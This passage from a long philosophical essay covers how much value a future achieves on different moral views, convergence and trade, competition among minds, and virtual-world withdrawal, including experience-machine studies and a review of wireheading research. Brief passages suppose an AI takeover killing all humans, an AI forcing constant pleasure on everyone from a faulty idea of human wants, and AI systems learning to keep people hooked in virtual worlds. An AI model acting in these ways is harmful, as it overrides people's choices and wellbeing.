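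They also give a model in which the factors are independent and each is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Each factor averages one half, so with five factors the expected value is:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.031

A future at the 75th percentile scores 0.034 and one at the 99.9th percentile scores 0.48, so the first is worth only about 7 percent as much as the second.

The model's result depends on multiplying the factors and treating them as independent. If the factors were averaged instead, five at half strength would be worth 0.5 rather than 0.03. Independence is also doubtful, because a wise and well-governed society would probably do well on many questions at once. If all five factors always had the same score, the expected value would rise to one sixth, or about 17 percent. That is more than five times the original figure, but most of the possible value would still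 be unrealised.

### Fussy views and easygoing ones

How much a common-sense utopia loses also depends on how value grows with scale. MacAskill and Moorhouse define a mostly great future as one with at least half the value of the best feasible future. They call a moral view fussy if it counts very few futures as mostly great, say less than 1 percent, assuming people try no harder than they do today to bring about the best outcome. An easygoing view counts many futures as mostly great.

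The most plausible unbounded views are linear, meaning that twice the resources, used equally well, produce twice the value. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the number of reachable galaxies at 20 billion, five times the figure Nesov uses. On a linear view, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value.

People could fill all the galaxies and still lose most of the possible value, because some uses of resources may be far better than others. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a survey in which more than half the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. They also quote Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love. They suspect he was exaggerating, but minds very different from ours might have experiences far beyond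 any human ones. If the best use of a star is a hundred times as good as a typical pleasant use, a universe filled with typical pleasant uses has only 1 percent of the value it could have had.

On a linear view, a gamble that has a 0.001 percent chance of a near-best future and otherwise ends in extinction is vastly better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia confined to our solar system. Many people take this unattractive consequence as a reason to prefer bounded views, on which value approaches a ceiling.

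MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a ceiling on value makes a mostly great future easy to reach only on a narrow group of bounded views. If the ceiling applies to the value of the whole universe, humanity's contribution is probably tiny compared with everything else in it, such as alien civilisations too far away to affect. A curve is nearly straight over a very short stretch, so in practice the value of humanity's contribution rises almost linearly with its size.

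The ceiling could instead apply only to the difference that humanity makes. The result then depends on how good and bad things are combined. Suppose the value of x star systems full of good lives is x / (1 + x). One such system is worth 0.5, ten are worth 0.91, and no number of them is worth more than 1. Bad lives count the same way, with a minus sign. Now suppose a civilisation fills the 10^22 reachable stars with good lives, except for one star system's worth of misery.

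- **Counting good and bad separately:** the good is worth almost exactly 1 and the bad −0.5, so the future is worth just under 0.5. It fails to be mostly great because of one part in 10^22.
- **Subtracting the bad before applying the ceiling:** the surplus of good lives is still about 10^22 star systems, so the future is worth almost 1.

Subtracting first seems to give the more sensible answer here, but it also has problems. A universe in which vast misery exactly cancels vast happiness would have a value of 0. Adding one star system with a common-sense utopia would raise that value to 0.5, so a change that is negligible at the scale of the universe would make the future mostly great. If there is no limit on how bad a future can be, this view may also support extinction, because a small chance of a terrible future outweighs a large chance of an excellent one.

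| View | What a mostly great future requires | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Unbounded and linear | Nearly all reachable resources, in close to their best use | Fussy |
| Ceiling on the value of the whole universe | Much the same, because humanity's contribution is so small | Fussy |
| Ceiling on humanity's contribution, good and bad counted separately | Almost no suffering or other bad things anywhere | Fussy |
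| Ceiling on humanity's contribution, bad subtracted first | A reasonably large surplus of good over bad | Easygoing |

Ordinary moral judgement favours the easygoing view. By MacAskill's coin-toss measure, a common-sense utopia with less than half the value of the best future is worse than a coin toss between the best future and extinction. Most people would probably be appalled by that gamble. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that such comparisons seem bizarre. They point out that someone can think a gamble has the better expected result and still think it wrong to take it on everyone's behalf.

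That reply won't satisfy people who reject the gamble because they think the utopia really is more valuable. They could also question the framework, which assumes that any two futures can be compared and given numbers, an assumption that MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves call very substantive. It is hard to write down a tidy formula for an easygoing view, and that is some evidence against such views, but it isn't obviously stronger evidence than the judgement that a hundred billion wonderfully happy people have most of what matters.

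Someone unsure which view is right can average across them, but the result depends on how the stakes on each view compare. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider someone who divides their confidence equally among an unbounded view, on which a common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001, and two bounded views, on which it is worth 0.8. The average is (0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8) / 3, or about 0.53, so the utopia only just counts as mostly great. But this average assumes that the gap between extinction and the best future matters equally on all three views, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think it should matter more on the unbounded one.

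The choice of method can reverse a decision. In one example, a cautious option offers a 90 percent chance of common-sense utopia, a 5 percent chance of the near-best future and a 5 percent chance of extinction. A risky option offers a 70 percent chance of the near-best future, a 20 percent chance of extinction and a 10 percent chance of dystopia. Simple averaging strongly favours the cautious option, but a method that compares the views in pairs and gives more weight to the unbounded view strongly favours the risky one.

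### Whether reflection and trade would lead people there

A narrow target may not be hard to hit if people aim for it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, but aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. People might aim for the best future too, and MacAskill and Moorhouse report that a surprising number of their early readers expected even a global dictator to work out what was valuable and pursue it.

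According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, people with very different beliefs agree on the value of health, wealth and freedom because these goods are useful for almost any purpose, so this encouraging agreement may not last once everyone has plenty. Someone who wants the most pleasure and someone who wants their preferences satisfied can both support a new hospital today, but they would want to create very different beings if they had the technology to redesign minds.

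People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and small differences between their views could grow large as they reflect more. Some of today's agreement may also come from social pressure. The Mormon church gave up polygamy in 1890, when its president announced a revelation after intense pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

Moral progress is a stronger argument for optimism, since slavery and many forms of discrimination no longer have defenders. But people judge history by the values it gave them, so they naturally think it has moved toward the right ones. Oppressed groups also won many of these changes by protesting, striking and persuading others. Chickens and people who don't yet exist can't do this, and a company could design digital minds that never complain.

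These points weaken the case for convergence, but they don't show that people will diverge. On reflection, people might find that many of their disagreements came from factual mistakes, and Greenblatt expects thoughtful people to converge largely on views like his. MacAskill and Moorhouse put more hope in trade among people who continue to disagree. For example, one group might care mainly about preserving wild nature near Earth, while another wants as many happy lives as possible anywhere. The second group could give up its claims near Earth in return for distant galaxies, and both might get nearly everything they want.

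Trade works less well when people want incompatible things from the same resources, and it can go badly if some of them threaten to create suffering unless others meet their demands. Early decisions that lock in one set of values could also prevent later bargaining. MacAskill and Moorhouse still consider partial agreement combined with trade the most likely route to a mostly great future. In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill estimated that if humanity survived, the future would on average achieve less than 1 percent of its potential. He raised his estimate to around 10 percent because of arguments about convergence and trade, then lowered it slightly, to between 5 and 10 percent, after closer analysis.

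### What competition could remove

People might agree about what is valuable and still lose it because it takes a lot of resources to keep. Nick Bostrom explored this possibility in his 2004 paper *The Future of Human Evolution*, where he considered what would happen if evolution continued among minds that could copy and redesign themselves.

In one of his scenarios, minds run on computers and people can buy mental abilities as services. Someone who needs arithmetic hires a specialised module instead of learning it, and may later hire others to write, plan and make personal decisions. People who still do everything themselves are less efficient and lose ground to those who hire modules. The economy could eventually consist of highly capable modules that exchange services. Technology would be more impressive than ever, but the economy would contain no complete minds and perhaps nothing conscious,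 and it would benefit nobody.

In another scenario, conscious minds remain but have no time for anything enjoyable. Humans evolved to like music, humour, play and conversation in conditions where these helped them survive or attract partners. Bostrom suggests that some of these activities serve as hard-to-fake displays of ability, and that better ways of proving ability could make such displays unnecessary. The most successful minds might then do nothing but repetitive work.

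Small differences in efficiency would be enough to shrink people's share of resources to almost nothing. Suppose people who value leisure hold 99 percent of all resources and increase them by 2 percent a year, while minds that only work hold 1 percent and increase theirs by 3 percent. After 1,000 years, the people who value leisure would hold about 0.6 percent. They could have been comfortable throughout, and nobody would have needed to take anything from them by force.

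Bostrom concludes that preventing this might require what he calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making authority at the highest level. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine, and it could tax or restrict the kinds of minds that would otherwise crowd out the rest. This remedy is dangerous because an authority strong enough to control evolution could also impose its own moral mistakes everywhere.

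Competition might also end without a singleton. Growth of 2 or 3 percent a year can't continue indefinitely with finite resources, and MacAskill and Moorhouse note that a settled star system may be easier to defend than to conquer. If so, once everything had been claimed, the owners could use their resources for whatever they valued without losing them to harder-working rivals. Settlers might also be able to take happiness with them using few extra resources, which one EA Forum contributor considered the main argument for expecting a good future. Bostrom's scenarios are most worrying if competition is intense before settlement begins, because the minds that value play may be gone by the time anyone has resources to spare for it.

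### The 2025 debate on extinction and better futures

Work on flourishing may achieve little even if most of the possible value is at risk. MacAskill regards this as the strongest argument against his position, which is why he claims only that such work has roughly the same priority as work on survival. His suggestions include preventing small groups from seizing power, giving AI systems good and reflective values, and making careful decisions about space and the rights of digital beings.

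This question was the main topic of the EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week*, held from 17 to 23 March 2025, a few months before the essays appeared. Participants marked on a scale how far they agreed that, at the margin, reducing the chance of "our extinction" was better than increasing the value of futures in which "we survive". A footnote defined "we" as all intelligent life originating on Earth, including AI, so an AI takeover that killed every human would not count as extinction if the AI systems survived.

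MacAskill warned that this definition would confuse people, because most work on AI safety would count as improving the futures in which "we" survive. Some participants followed the definition and voted for better futures because they were worried about AI. Another thought the footnote completely changed the statement's meaning, so they ignored the footnote and voted fairly strongly for reducing extinction. People with similar priorities could therefore vote on opposite sides, which makes the votes a poor guide to how participants ranked the outcomes.

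Several people voted for reducing extinction risk only because they doubted that anyone could improve the long-term future in other ways. One of them accepted that moving from 98 to 99 percent of the possible value would be as good as moving from 0 to 1 percent, but thought extinction was one of the few things whose effects would reliably last. Another was uneasy about shaping the future beyond making sure it exists, because visions that would have seemed unobjectionable a century ago would probably look bad today. Someone else felt more comfortable leaving such choices to wiser successors.

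MacAskill's answer to the worry about imposing present values is that people should act as if they have almost no idea what the best future looks like, and aim for "viatopia", a state from which society can find its own way to a near-best outcome. In such a state, existential risk is low, many moral views can flourish and people make major decisions after careful thought. This aim overlaps considerably with preventing catastrophe, and one participant argued that activities serving both purposes influence the future more than those that improve it without making survival more likely.

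Some participants rejected the assumption that survival is good on average. If the future is likely to contain more suffering than happiness, preventing extinction makes things worse, and the only worthwhile work is on improving the future's quality. Others thought the debate itself was a mistake. One argued that few projects affect only survival or only quality, and that publicly weighing extinction against other losses would alienate people who might support work on both.

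When MacAskill announced the essays in August 2025, a reader suggested that improving the future is a safer goal than ensuring survival, since survival can turn out badly. MacAskill agreed but acknowledged the objection that particular attempts to improve the future may not be safe. Giving digital beings rights, for example, could protect them from abuse but also let them outvote humanity almost immediately. Some readers would consider a world run by a happy digital majority a success, while others would consider it permanent human disempowerment.

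## Would living in virtual worlds be a loss?

People who kept control of their AI systems could still decide to spend most of their lives in simulated environments and give up projects outside them. Whether this virtual withdrawal would be a loss depends on what people do in those environments, who else is there and how many lives their civilisation goes on to support.

### Four kinds of virtual life

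Discussions of life in virtual reality often run together four very different cases:

- Shared virtual worlds: people meet one another in a computer-generated environment, as players of online games already do, and can make friends, argue and work together.
- Private worlds: each person lives alone in a simulation with artificial companions.
- Wireheading: a device stimulates the brain's reward system directly, so people feel pleasure without doing or perceiving anything that would normally cause it.
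- Digital minds: the people are themselves software, such as detailed emulations of human brains, so every environment they live in is computed.

The table ranks the cases from 1 (best) to 4, with an equals sign for ties. The ranking assumes that digital minds are conscious and live together, and that people in private worlds believe their companions are real people when those companions have no feelings.

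| Case | Contact with others | Achievement | Truth | Pleasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared virtual worlds | 1= | 1= | 1= | 4 |
| Digital minds | 1= | 1= | 1= | 2 |
| Private worlds | 3= | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Wireheading | 3= | 4 | 3 | 1 |

Shared worlds come last for pleasure because other people don't always do what one would like. Digital minds rank higher because designers could increase their capacity for enjoyment. Wireheading ranks above private worlds on truth only because someone in constant bliss may have few beliefs about the world, and so few false ones. If people in private worlds knew that their companions were artificial, they would avoid the worst deception, and private worlds would rank higher on truth.

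Someone who cares only about pleasure will rank wireheading first, while someone who cares about the other three things will rank it at or near the bottom.

### Nozick's experience machine

The best-known argument that pleasure isn't enough concerns a private world. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted. They would float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains while thinking they were writing a great novel or making a friend. They would choose the experiences beforehand and, once inside, believe they were really happening. Anyone could use a machine, so nobody would have to stay outside to look after the others.

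Nozick thought people should refuse to enter the machine. Lindsey (2023), in *Choosing the experience machine*, sets out his three reasons. People want to do certain things, not just experience doing them. They also want to be a certain kind of person, and someone floating in a tank is neither brave nor kind. Finally, the machine offers only what humans have put into it, so it cuts people off from any deeper reality.

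All three reasons count against wireheading, but they are much weaker against shared virtual worlds, where only the third still clearly applies. Someone who spends months in such a world teaching a stranger to play an instrument has really taught them and has really been patient.

Nozick was arguing against hedonism about wellbeing, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life better or worse for the person living it. If hedonism is true, people should enter the machine whenever it offers them a more pleasant life. Most people say they would refuse, and many philosophers have treated this as decisive evidence that hedonism is false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* describes the argument more cautiously, as an inference to the best explanation. Most people value wealth, but that doesn't show that those who don't are mistaken. Likewise, the refusals support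 Nozick only if the value of reality is the best explanation for them.

### What people choose when researchers change the question

One rival explanation is that people refuse the machine because of status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. To test this, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the choice in a 2010 study. In his scenario, as The Chronicle of Higher Education retold it, a man comes to your door, apologises for a mix-up, explains that your whole life so far has been a computer program, and asks whether you would like to be unplugged.

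De Brigard gave different versions to groups of 24 students. When he told students that their real life was that of a prisoner in a maximum-security prison, 87 percent chose to stay in the machine, according to *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland 2017). When their real life was that of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, 50 percent chose to stay. In another version, he told students only that their real life was nothing like the life they had known, and 59 percent chose to stay.

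Dan Weijers tried to remove the bias without reversing it. For *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), he gave questionnaires to four first-year university classes, two in philosophy and two in marketing. Each student read one of seven scenarios. Of the 79 who read Nozick's original scenario, 66 (84 percent) preferred reality. Another scenario described a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, with nearly all his best experiences in the machine. Weijers asked which would be best for the stranger, leaving aside his family and friends. About 55 percent of the students who read this scenario chose the machine.

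In conference slides titled *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) reports how much three changes to Nozick's story raised support for the machine. Removing distractions, such as worries that the machine might fail, raised it by 16 percentage points. Asking about a stranger instead of oneself added 12, and saying that the stranger had spent half their life so far in the machine added another 12.

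The slides also report a test of how much relationships matter. Weijers offered 140 American adults, recruited online, a permanent place in a private machine, and 42 percent thought it best for themselves to accept. He told another 101 people that all their family and friends had already entered their own machines and would never be in contact again, and 68 percent of this group thought it best to accept. In both versions the machine offered only imitations of their relatives, so the 26-point difference suggests that much of reality's appeal comes from the particular people in it.

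In Weijers's story about Boris, life in the machine is much more enjoyable than life in reality. Rowland instead gave 81 people a version in which both lives would be equally happy, and 73 of them said Boris should choose the real one. However, the questionnaire had no option for people who thought the two lives equally good. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that even someone almost certain of hedonism should choose reality here, because they would lose no happiness by doing so and reality might turn out to matter. Rowland replies that only one of the 73 said they would have ticked "makes no difference", and that most of their explanations mentioned the value of reality itself.

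In the 2020 survey that Bourget and Chalmers (2023) describe in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, 77 percent of the 1,642 philosophers who answered the question would not enter the experience machine or leaned that way, 13 percent would enter or leaned that way, and the rest gave other answers. Bourget and Chalmers explain in *Editors' thoughts* that the question was whether people would enter, not whether entering would be rational, and that respondents had to fill in the details of the machine themselves. Some may therefore have refused because of duties to their families.

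| Choice | Who answered | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick's original machine | 79 students | 16% |
| Stay in the machine or go to prison in reality | 24 students | 87% |
| Stay in the machine or be rich in Monaco | 24 students | 50% |
| More pleasant machine or reality, for a stranger who has known both | About 80 students | 55% |
| Private machine, family and friends outside | 140 US adults | 42% |
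| Private machine, family and friends in their own machines | 101 US adults | 68% |
| Machine or reality, equally happy | 81 adults | 10% |
| "Would you enter?" | 1,642 philosophers | 13% |

Fewer studies bear on wireheading. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the machine with a pill that makes people feel much better but leaves their perception of the world unchanged. Support rose from 29 percent for the machine to 53 percent for the pill. In a 2021 study at a Chinese university, Inglis described a future in which every sentient being receives constant, heroin-like pleasure and experiences no world at all. Only 5.3 percent of participants called it a good future that people should aim for. These studies used different questions and participants, but they suggest that many people would accept artificial pleasure as an addition to their lives, while very few want it to replace everything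 else.

### What status quo bias does and does not show

The experiments weaken Nozick's argument that people value reality for its own sake. Some of the 84 percent who refused his machine did so because they misread or resisted the story. Weijers found signs of this in about a third of the refusers' explanations, including worries that the machine might break. In a 2018 study, Guido Löhr found similar failures to imagine the story as told among 46 percent of the philosophers who chose reality, compared with 39 percent of the non-philosophers who did.

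But the experiments don't show that reality has no value. De Brigard's students imagined having always lived in the machine, so keeping things as they were meant staying in it. As Rowland points out, this reverses status quo bias rather than removing it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the drop to 13 percent choosing reality as evidence of status quo bias, but that figure comes from the prison version. Someone who values reality a great deal might still reasonably prefer a pleasant illusion to prison.

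Rowland thinks many people value both pleasure and reality but give pleasure more weight. That would explain why far more of De Brigard's students stayed in the machine when the alternative was prison than when it was Monaco. It would also explain why a small majority chose the machine for Boris when it was more enjoyable than reality, while nearly everyone chose reality for him when the two lives were equally happy.

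A preference for one's present life also isn't always irrational. Basil Smith, another critic of De Brigard, argued that people who leave the machine lose all the relationships they have known. Someone who stays for that reason may care about particular people rather than familiarity. Weijers's result with families and friends supports this explanation, but doesn't show how much of the original effect the explanation accounts for.

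The bias could affect how people judge virtual withdrawal both before and after the move. People living outside virtual worlds may reject them mainly because they are unfamiliar, and people who grew up inside one may want to stay mainly because it is familiar. Opposition to the idea today or contentment among a later virtual population would therefore not settle whether anything of value had been lost.

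### Chalmers and Carlsmith on contact with reality

In *Reality+* (2022), the philosopher David Chalmers argues that virtual objects are real objects made of digital processes, just as physical objects are made of particles, and that virtual worlds are therefore not illusions. Hasselberger (2024), in *All Aboard for Virtual Utopia?*, quotes him as saying that "you can lead a fully meaningful life in a virtual world." Chalmers distinguishes such worlds from Nozick's experience machine because their inhabitants could make their own decisions and meet other people. He accepts that some people may prefer physical surroundings but doesn't think it irrational to prefer artificial ones.

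He also thinks mature virtual worlds could be better than physical life in some respects. Space on Earth is scarce, but everyone could have a virtual mansion or even a virtual planet. People could climb mountains without the risk of freezing to death, and those whose bodies now prevent them from climbing could climb them too.

Hasselberger replies that immersive technology cuts people off from their surroundings and from the living companions near them. He suspects that the ideal rests on too narrow a view of the body and the natural world. Today's headsets convey sight and sound far better than touch, and hardly convey smell or taste. Chalmers treats these gaps as engineering problems. If he is right, Hasselberger's worry about neglected companions would still apply to someone who moves into a virtual world while their family stays outside, but less so if the whole family went together.

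Carlsmith defends caring about reality, but his main point is that being inside a machine doesn't settle whether someone is in contact with it, so he disagrees with Chalmers less than it first seems. It also matters whether other conscious people are there, how wrong the person is about the simulated world and the world beyond it, and whether they know where they are.

He imagines a physicist who passionately studies the laws of her simulated world. The machine feeds her results from a particle collider that never ran, even in the simulation, and makes her overlook the errors in her reasoning. She feels all the joy of discovery without discovering anything. In another example, a political activist wins victories the machine has arranged, for friends who don't exist and a cause that would harm the people it affects if they were real. Both cases resemble Yudkowsky's example of a mind that wants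 the right feelings but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything.

Carlsmith then describes the choice he finds most revealing. You learn that you have always lived alone in such a machine, deceived about everything that matters to you. You can stay and forget this, or leave for a real world where you would have somewhat less pleasure, but where people can know you and you can truly find things out. He usually prefers to leave, though he hesitates if real life would be drab and exhausting. He doesn't claim everyone must agree. A friend of his would happily enter a machine once the world's problems were solved, and Carlsmith would be glad for him to have the chance.

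The two philosophers therefore disagree much less about shared worlds than about private deception. A friendship between two people who know they are in a virtual world passes Carlsmith's tests about as well as a friendship by letter. He says himself that the issue isn't whether a world is made of bits or atoms.

Knowing a virtual world is still different from knowing the universe that contains it. Hutter (2012) remarks in *Can Intelligence Explode?* that isolated virtual people who understood the computation behind their world would have no fundamental laws of that world left to look for. Physicists among them would have to study the universe outside, which they could do through telescopes and laboratories if somebody kept these running. For people in shared worlds who aren't deceived, most of the loss of truth would therefore come from giving up projects outside those worlds.

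### People who are software

A mind that has always been software has no physical life to withdraw from. It could still learn about the universe through cameras and act in it through robots. Its contact with reality would depend on accurate information and some ability to act, much as a human's does.

The greater uncertainties are whether an uploaded mind would be conscious and whether it would be the same person. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 54 percent of philosophers who answered a question about replacing a person's brain with a digital emulation accepted or leaned toward the view that the person would die, while 27 percent favored survival. If the majority is right, a society that uploaded everyone would kill its members and create successors who remembered being them. That would count as the replacement of humanity rather than virtual withdrawal, even if everyone had looked forward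 to it.

On another question, 39 percent accepted or leaned toward the view that some future AI systems will be conscious, and 27 percent rejected it or leaned against it. Digital minds share first place in three columns of the ranking only if they are conscious.

### Purpose when nothing needs doing

Even an honest, shared virtual world might seem to lack serious purpose, but people could also lose their purpose in the physical world. Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) considers a "solved world", in which society is well governed and technology can do almost anything better than people can. Work would be unnecessary, and so would many of the activities that people now expect to enjoy instead. People would not need to exercise if a drug kept them fit, or to study if a machine could add the knowledge directly to their brains. Parents might wonder whether a robot could look after their child better.

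Bostrom thinks much of value could remain. People could feel great pleasure and have rich experiences of beauty or understanding. They could do things for their own sake, and set themselves artificial goals that they can reach only by their own effort. Some purposes might survive because of ties to other people and to tradition. For example, if a friend wants you in particular to sing at their wedding, a machine that sings better can't do it for you.

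The philosopher John Danaher puts more weight on games in *Automation and Utopia* (2019). He builds on Bernard Suits's account of playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. Golfers, for example, could carry the ball to the hole but choose to hit it with clubs. Danaher thinks a society without work could flourish by playing games, which can demand skill, courage and cooperation. He calls this a virtual utopia, though it could include games played without computers, such as chess across a wooden table.

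Chess partly supports this view. Computers have been far stronger than the best humans for decades, yet people still compete for the world championship and admire those who do, so the achievement doesn't depend on producing moves that nobody else could. But games would be a less satisfying replacement for everything else people do. A doctor who wants to cure a disease wants patients to recover, and curing invented patients of an invented disease wouldn't satisfy that wish. If the real patients are already well, though, she has lost her purpose because the world has improved.

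Whether games provide achievement also depends on the kind of virtual world people live in. In a shared world, opponents can win and the rules can stay fixed. In a private world that always adjusts to keep its owner happy, the owner's victories are worth no more than those of Carlsmith's activist. A private world could allow real failure, but only if its owner chose that.

Yampolskiy's "i-risk", in which machines leave people without a reason to live, is partly separate from withdrawal into virtual worlds. People in a physical civilisation spread across the galaxy could lose their reason to live if AI systems did all the exploring, while people in a virtual world with difficult games and close friendships might keep theirs.

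### Personal universes as a way to settle disputes

Yampolskiy has also proposed private worlds to solve a problem in AI alignment. People want incompatible things, so a system can't follow everyone's values at once. His paper *Personal Universes* (2019) suggests that advanced AI could give each person a simulated universe designed around that person's values. One person might live in a strict religious society and another in a world without religion, and neither would have to win a political argument. The system would only have to work out what each individual wanted, not how to combine everyone's values.

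Giving each person their own virtual world would avoid many of the disputes that might otherwise prevent people from sharing a good future. It works best for preferences about one's own life. It can't give someone back their real former partner if the partner doesn't want to return. It also can't satisfy people whose values concern what happens everywhere. Someone who wants nobody to suffer will still object if the inhabitants of a neighbour's world are miserable.

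Carlsmith thinks that sufficiently sophisticated simulated people would plausibly be conscious. The owner of a personal universe is alone if the simulated companions have no experiences. If they do have experiences, they are people too, and someone has designed their lives to suit another person's wishes. Protecting them would require rules that apply in every universe, so people would still have to agree on some values.

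People would also have to divide the available computers and trust whatever system ran them. An owner who seemed all-powerful inside a personal universe might have no influence over the system that could switch that universe off. This resembles life under the guardian that nobody can remove, except that each person would rule their own world. Letting people visit one another or live together would reduce the loneliness, but it would also bring back some of the conflicts that the proposal was meant to avoid.

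### Why scale matters more than virtuality

A virtual civilisation could be tiny or immense. Hutter distinguishes inward growth, in which a society turns a fixed amount of matter into better and better computers, from outward growth, in which it turns more and more matter into computers. Inward growth ends when the computers are as good as physics allows, while outward growth can continue until the society has used all the matter it can reach.

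In an essay for the Rotman Institute of Philosophy, Nicholas McGinnis argues that moving everyone into experience machines could become a duty if it were the only way to give people a high standard of living without ruining the Earth. He calculates that 7 billion machines of 15 square feet each would cover about 3,800 square miles, less than the area of Connecticut. Experiences may be worth less in a machine than in reality, a difference he calls the "illusion cost", but he thinks preventing immense suffering could justify that loss. The rest of the planet could recover, and people might eventually leave the machines.

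The comparison with a civilisation in space is very different. Suppose the number of good lives at any one time depends on the available energy and on how much energy each life needs:

number of lives = available energy × lives per unit of energy

For illustration, the table assumes that a virtual life needs only a millionth of the energy of a physical one. It again assumes 4 × 10^20 reachable stars, all equally bright. The Earth receives about one part in 2 billion of the Sun's light, so using all of the Sun's light would give about 2 billion times as much energy. A physical civilisation that uses all the sunlight reaching the Earth counts as 1.

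| Kind of life | One planet | One star | All reachable stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | 1 | 2 × 10^9 | 8 × 10^29 |
| Virtual | 10^6 | 2 × 10^15 | 8 × 10^35 |

Making life virtual multiplies the number of lives a civilisation can support by a million. Expanding from one planet to all the reachable stars multiplies it by 8 × 10^29. A physical civilisation that used the light of a single star would support 2,000 times as many lives as a virtual one confined to a planet. If both spread across the stars, the virtual civilisation would support a million times as many lives as the physical one.

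Valuing virtual lives less because they are illusory hardly affects this result. If each virtual life were worth only half as much as a physical one, the virtual civilisation among the stars would still be worth 500,000 times as much as the physical one. A virtual life would have to lose more than 99.9999 percent of its value before the physical civilisation was worth more. The estimate of a million could be wrong by a large factor, but a smaller gain in efficiency would still favour virtual lives unless the illusion made them worth far less.

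On an unbounded view, withdrawing into virtual worlds on one planet is therefore almost as bad as extinction with nothing after it, even if everyone there is blissfully happy. But someone who cares mainly about the people now alive may see no loss, just as they may when survivors keep only one star.

Even a hedonist could object to such a withdrawal. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone who wants the greatest total happiness should stay out of the experience machine as long as they can bring more happiness to others from outside. The same reasoning applies to a civilisation that could still fill other star systems with happy lives.

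A civilisation could expand into space without keeping many people outside virtual worlds. AI systems could build computers around distant stars while nearly all humans lived in virtual worlds, as long as people still wanted this and could direct the work. The reachable resources shrink so slowly that, on this measure, a civilisation could spend 10,000 years absorbed in games before expanding and lose almost nothing, though it would lose nearly everything if it never expanded.

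## Could most of humanity withdraw into virtual worlds for good?

On an unbounded view, virtual withdrawal is a catastrophe only if it lasts, which means that nobody who stays outside or comes later ever takes up the abandoned projects again. The usual account of how this could happen has four steps:

1. Technology offers artificial rewards that are stronger and easier to get than those of ordinary life.
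2. AI systems do most of the work and a basic income supports everyone, so people can spend nearly all their time on these rewards.
3. People have fewer children and neglect the outside world, including power stations, laboratories and their own health.
4. Either the population and economy shrink until civilisation collapses, or machines take over the upkeep and people come to depend on them.

If mass withdrawal into virtual worlds caused society to collapse, the collapse would tend to end the withdrawal. Virtual worlds need electricity, computers and repairs, so without upkeep they will eventually shut down and the survivors will have to live outside them. A lasting withdrawal is easier to imagine if machines do the upkeep. But people who depend entirely on machines may no longer be able to direct them, in which case the outcome is also permanent disempowerment.

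### Turchin and Denkenberger on wireheading

Turchin and Denkenberger (2018) examine this mechanism in the most detail in *Wireheading as a Possible Contributor to Civilizational Decline*. They use "wireheading" broadly, to cover drugs, games and social media as well as electrodes in the brain. They draw on medicine, animal experiments and science fiction to reason about what could go wrong, but they don't model how an epidemic of artificial pleasure would spread or estimate its probability. When Turchin posted the text on the EA Forum, he wrote that the ideas were years old and that he needed feedback on them.

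Turchin and Denkenberger describe several routes to the brain's reward system. Biotechnology could let people make drugs at home. In 2015 researchers created a yeast that produces the opioid hydrocodone, and police would struggle to tell such a yeast from an ordinary one. Drugs can lose their effect as users build up tolerance, but Turchin and Denkenberger think electrical stimulation avoids this because it acts on neurons directly. The reward system is hard to reach, however, because it lies deep in the brain. Surgeons already implant electrodes there to treat Parkinson's disease, but the procedure costs $30,000 to $50,000 and carries a 3 percent risk of brain haemorrhage. Devices outside the skull are safer but can't yet target the right area precisely. Future implants might be small enough to inject.

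An AI system could keep people in virtual worlds without access to their brains by learning which plots, sounds and scores keep each person playing, much as social networks learn what to show their users. Digital minds might be able to adjust their own sense of reward. Turchin and Denkenberger also consider an AI system that forces constant pleasure on everyone because its designers gave it a faulty idea of what people want.

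Some of their evidence is dated. The 49,000 opioid deaths they cite occurred in the United States in 2017, and they were considering the games of 2018 when they judged that gaming can't be catastrophic, because it harms only a few of its millions of players. They expected that brain-stimulating technologies could multiply rapidly within 10 to 30 years, or between 2028 and 2048.

In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner let rats stimulate their own brains by pressing a lever. Turchin and Denkenberger point out that the experiment never measured whether the rats would keep pressing until they starved, as people often say they did, because Olds and Milner killed the rats to examine them. In a later experiment, most monkeys with unlimited access to cocaine or amphetamines died in less than five days, but three of the five that received another stimulant, diethylpropion, survived for about a month.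 A woman with an electrode implanted for pain relief used it all day and neglected her hygiene and her family. She sometimes begged her relatives to limit her access to the stimulator, then demanded it back. Turchin and Denkenberger conclude that death by starvation isn't inevitable, but that artificial reward can kill in many other ways, such as overdose and self-neglect.

To threaten civilisation, a "super-drug" would have to work worldwide, last for a human lifetime and affect a large part of the population. They list eight features that would make it dangerous:

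- It consists of knowledge or of materials that anyone can get.
- It is simple to use.
- It tempts users to keep raising the dose.
- It gives users a reason to pass it on.
- Its long-term harm isn't obvious until many people have adopted it.
- It seems harmless or even useful at first.
- It spreads faster than police and public health campaigns can respond.
- It comes with an ideology that justifies it, such as short-term hedonism.

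Virtual worlds would be less likely to cause a catastrophe if they harmed people very quickly or very slowly. If users died within days, other people would stay away, and if the damage took generations to appear, society would have time to adapt.

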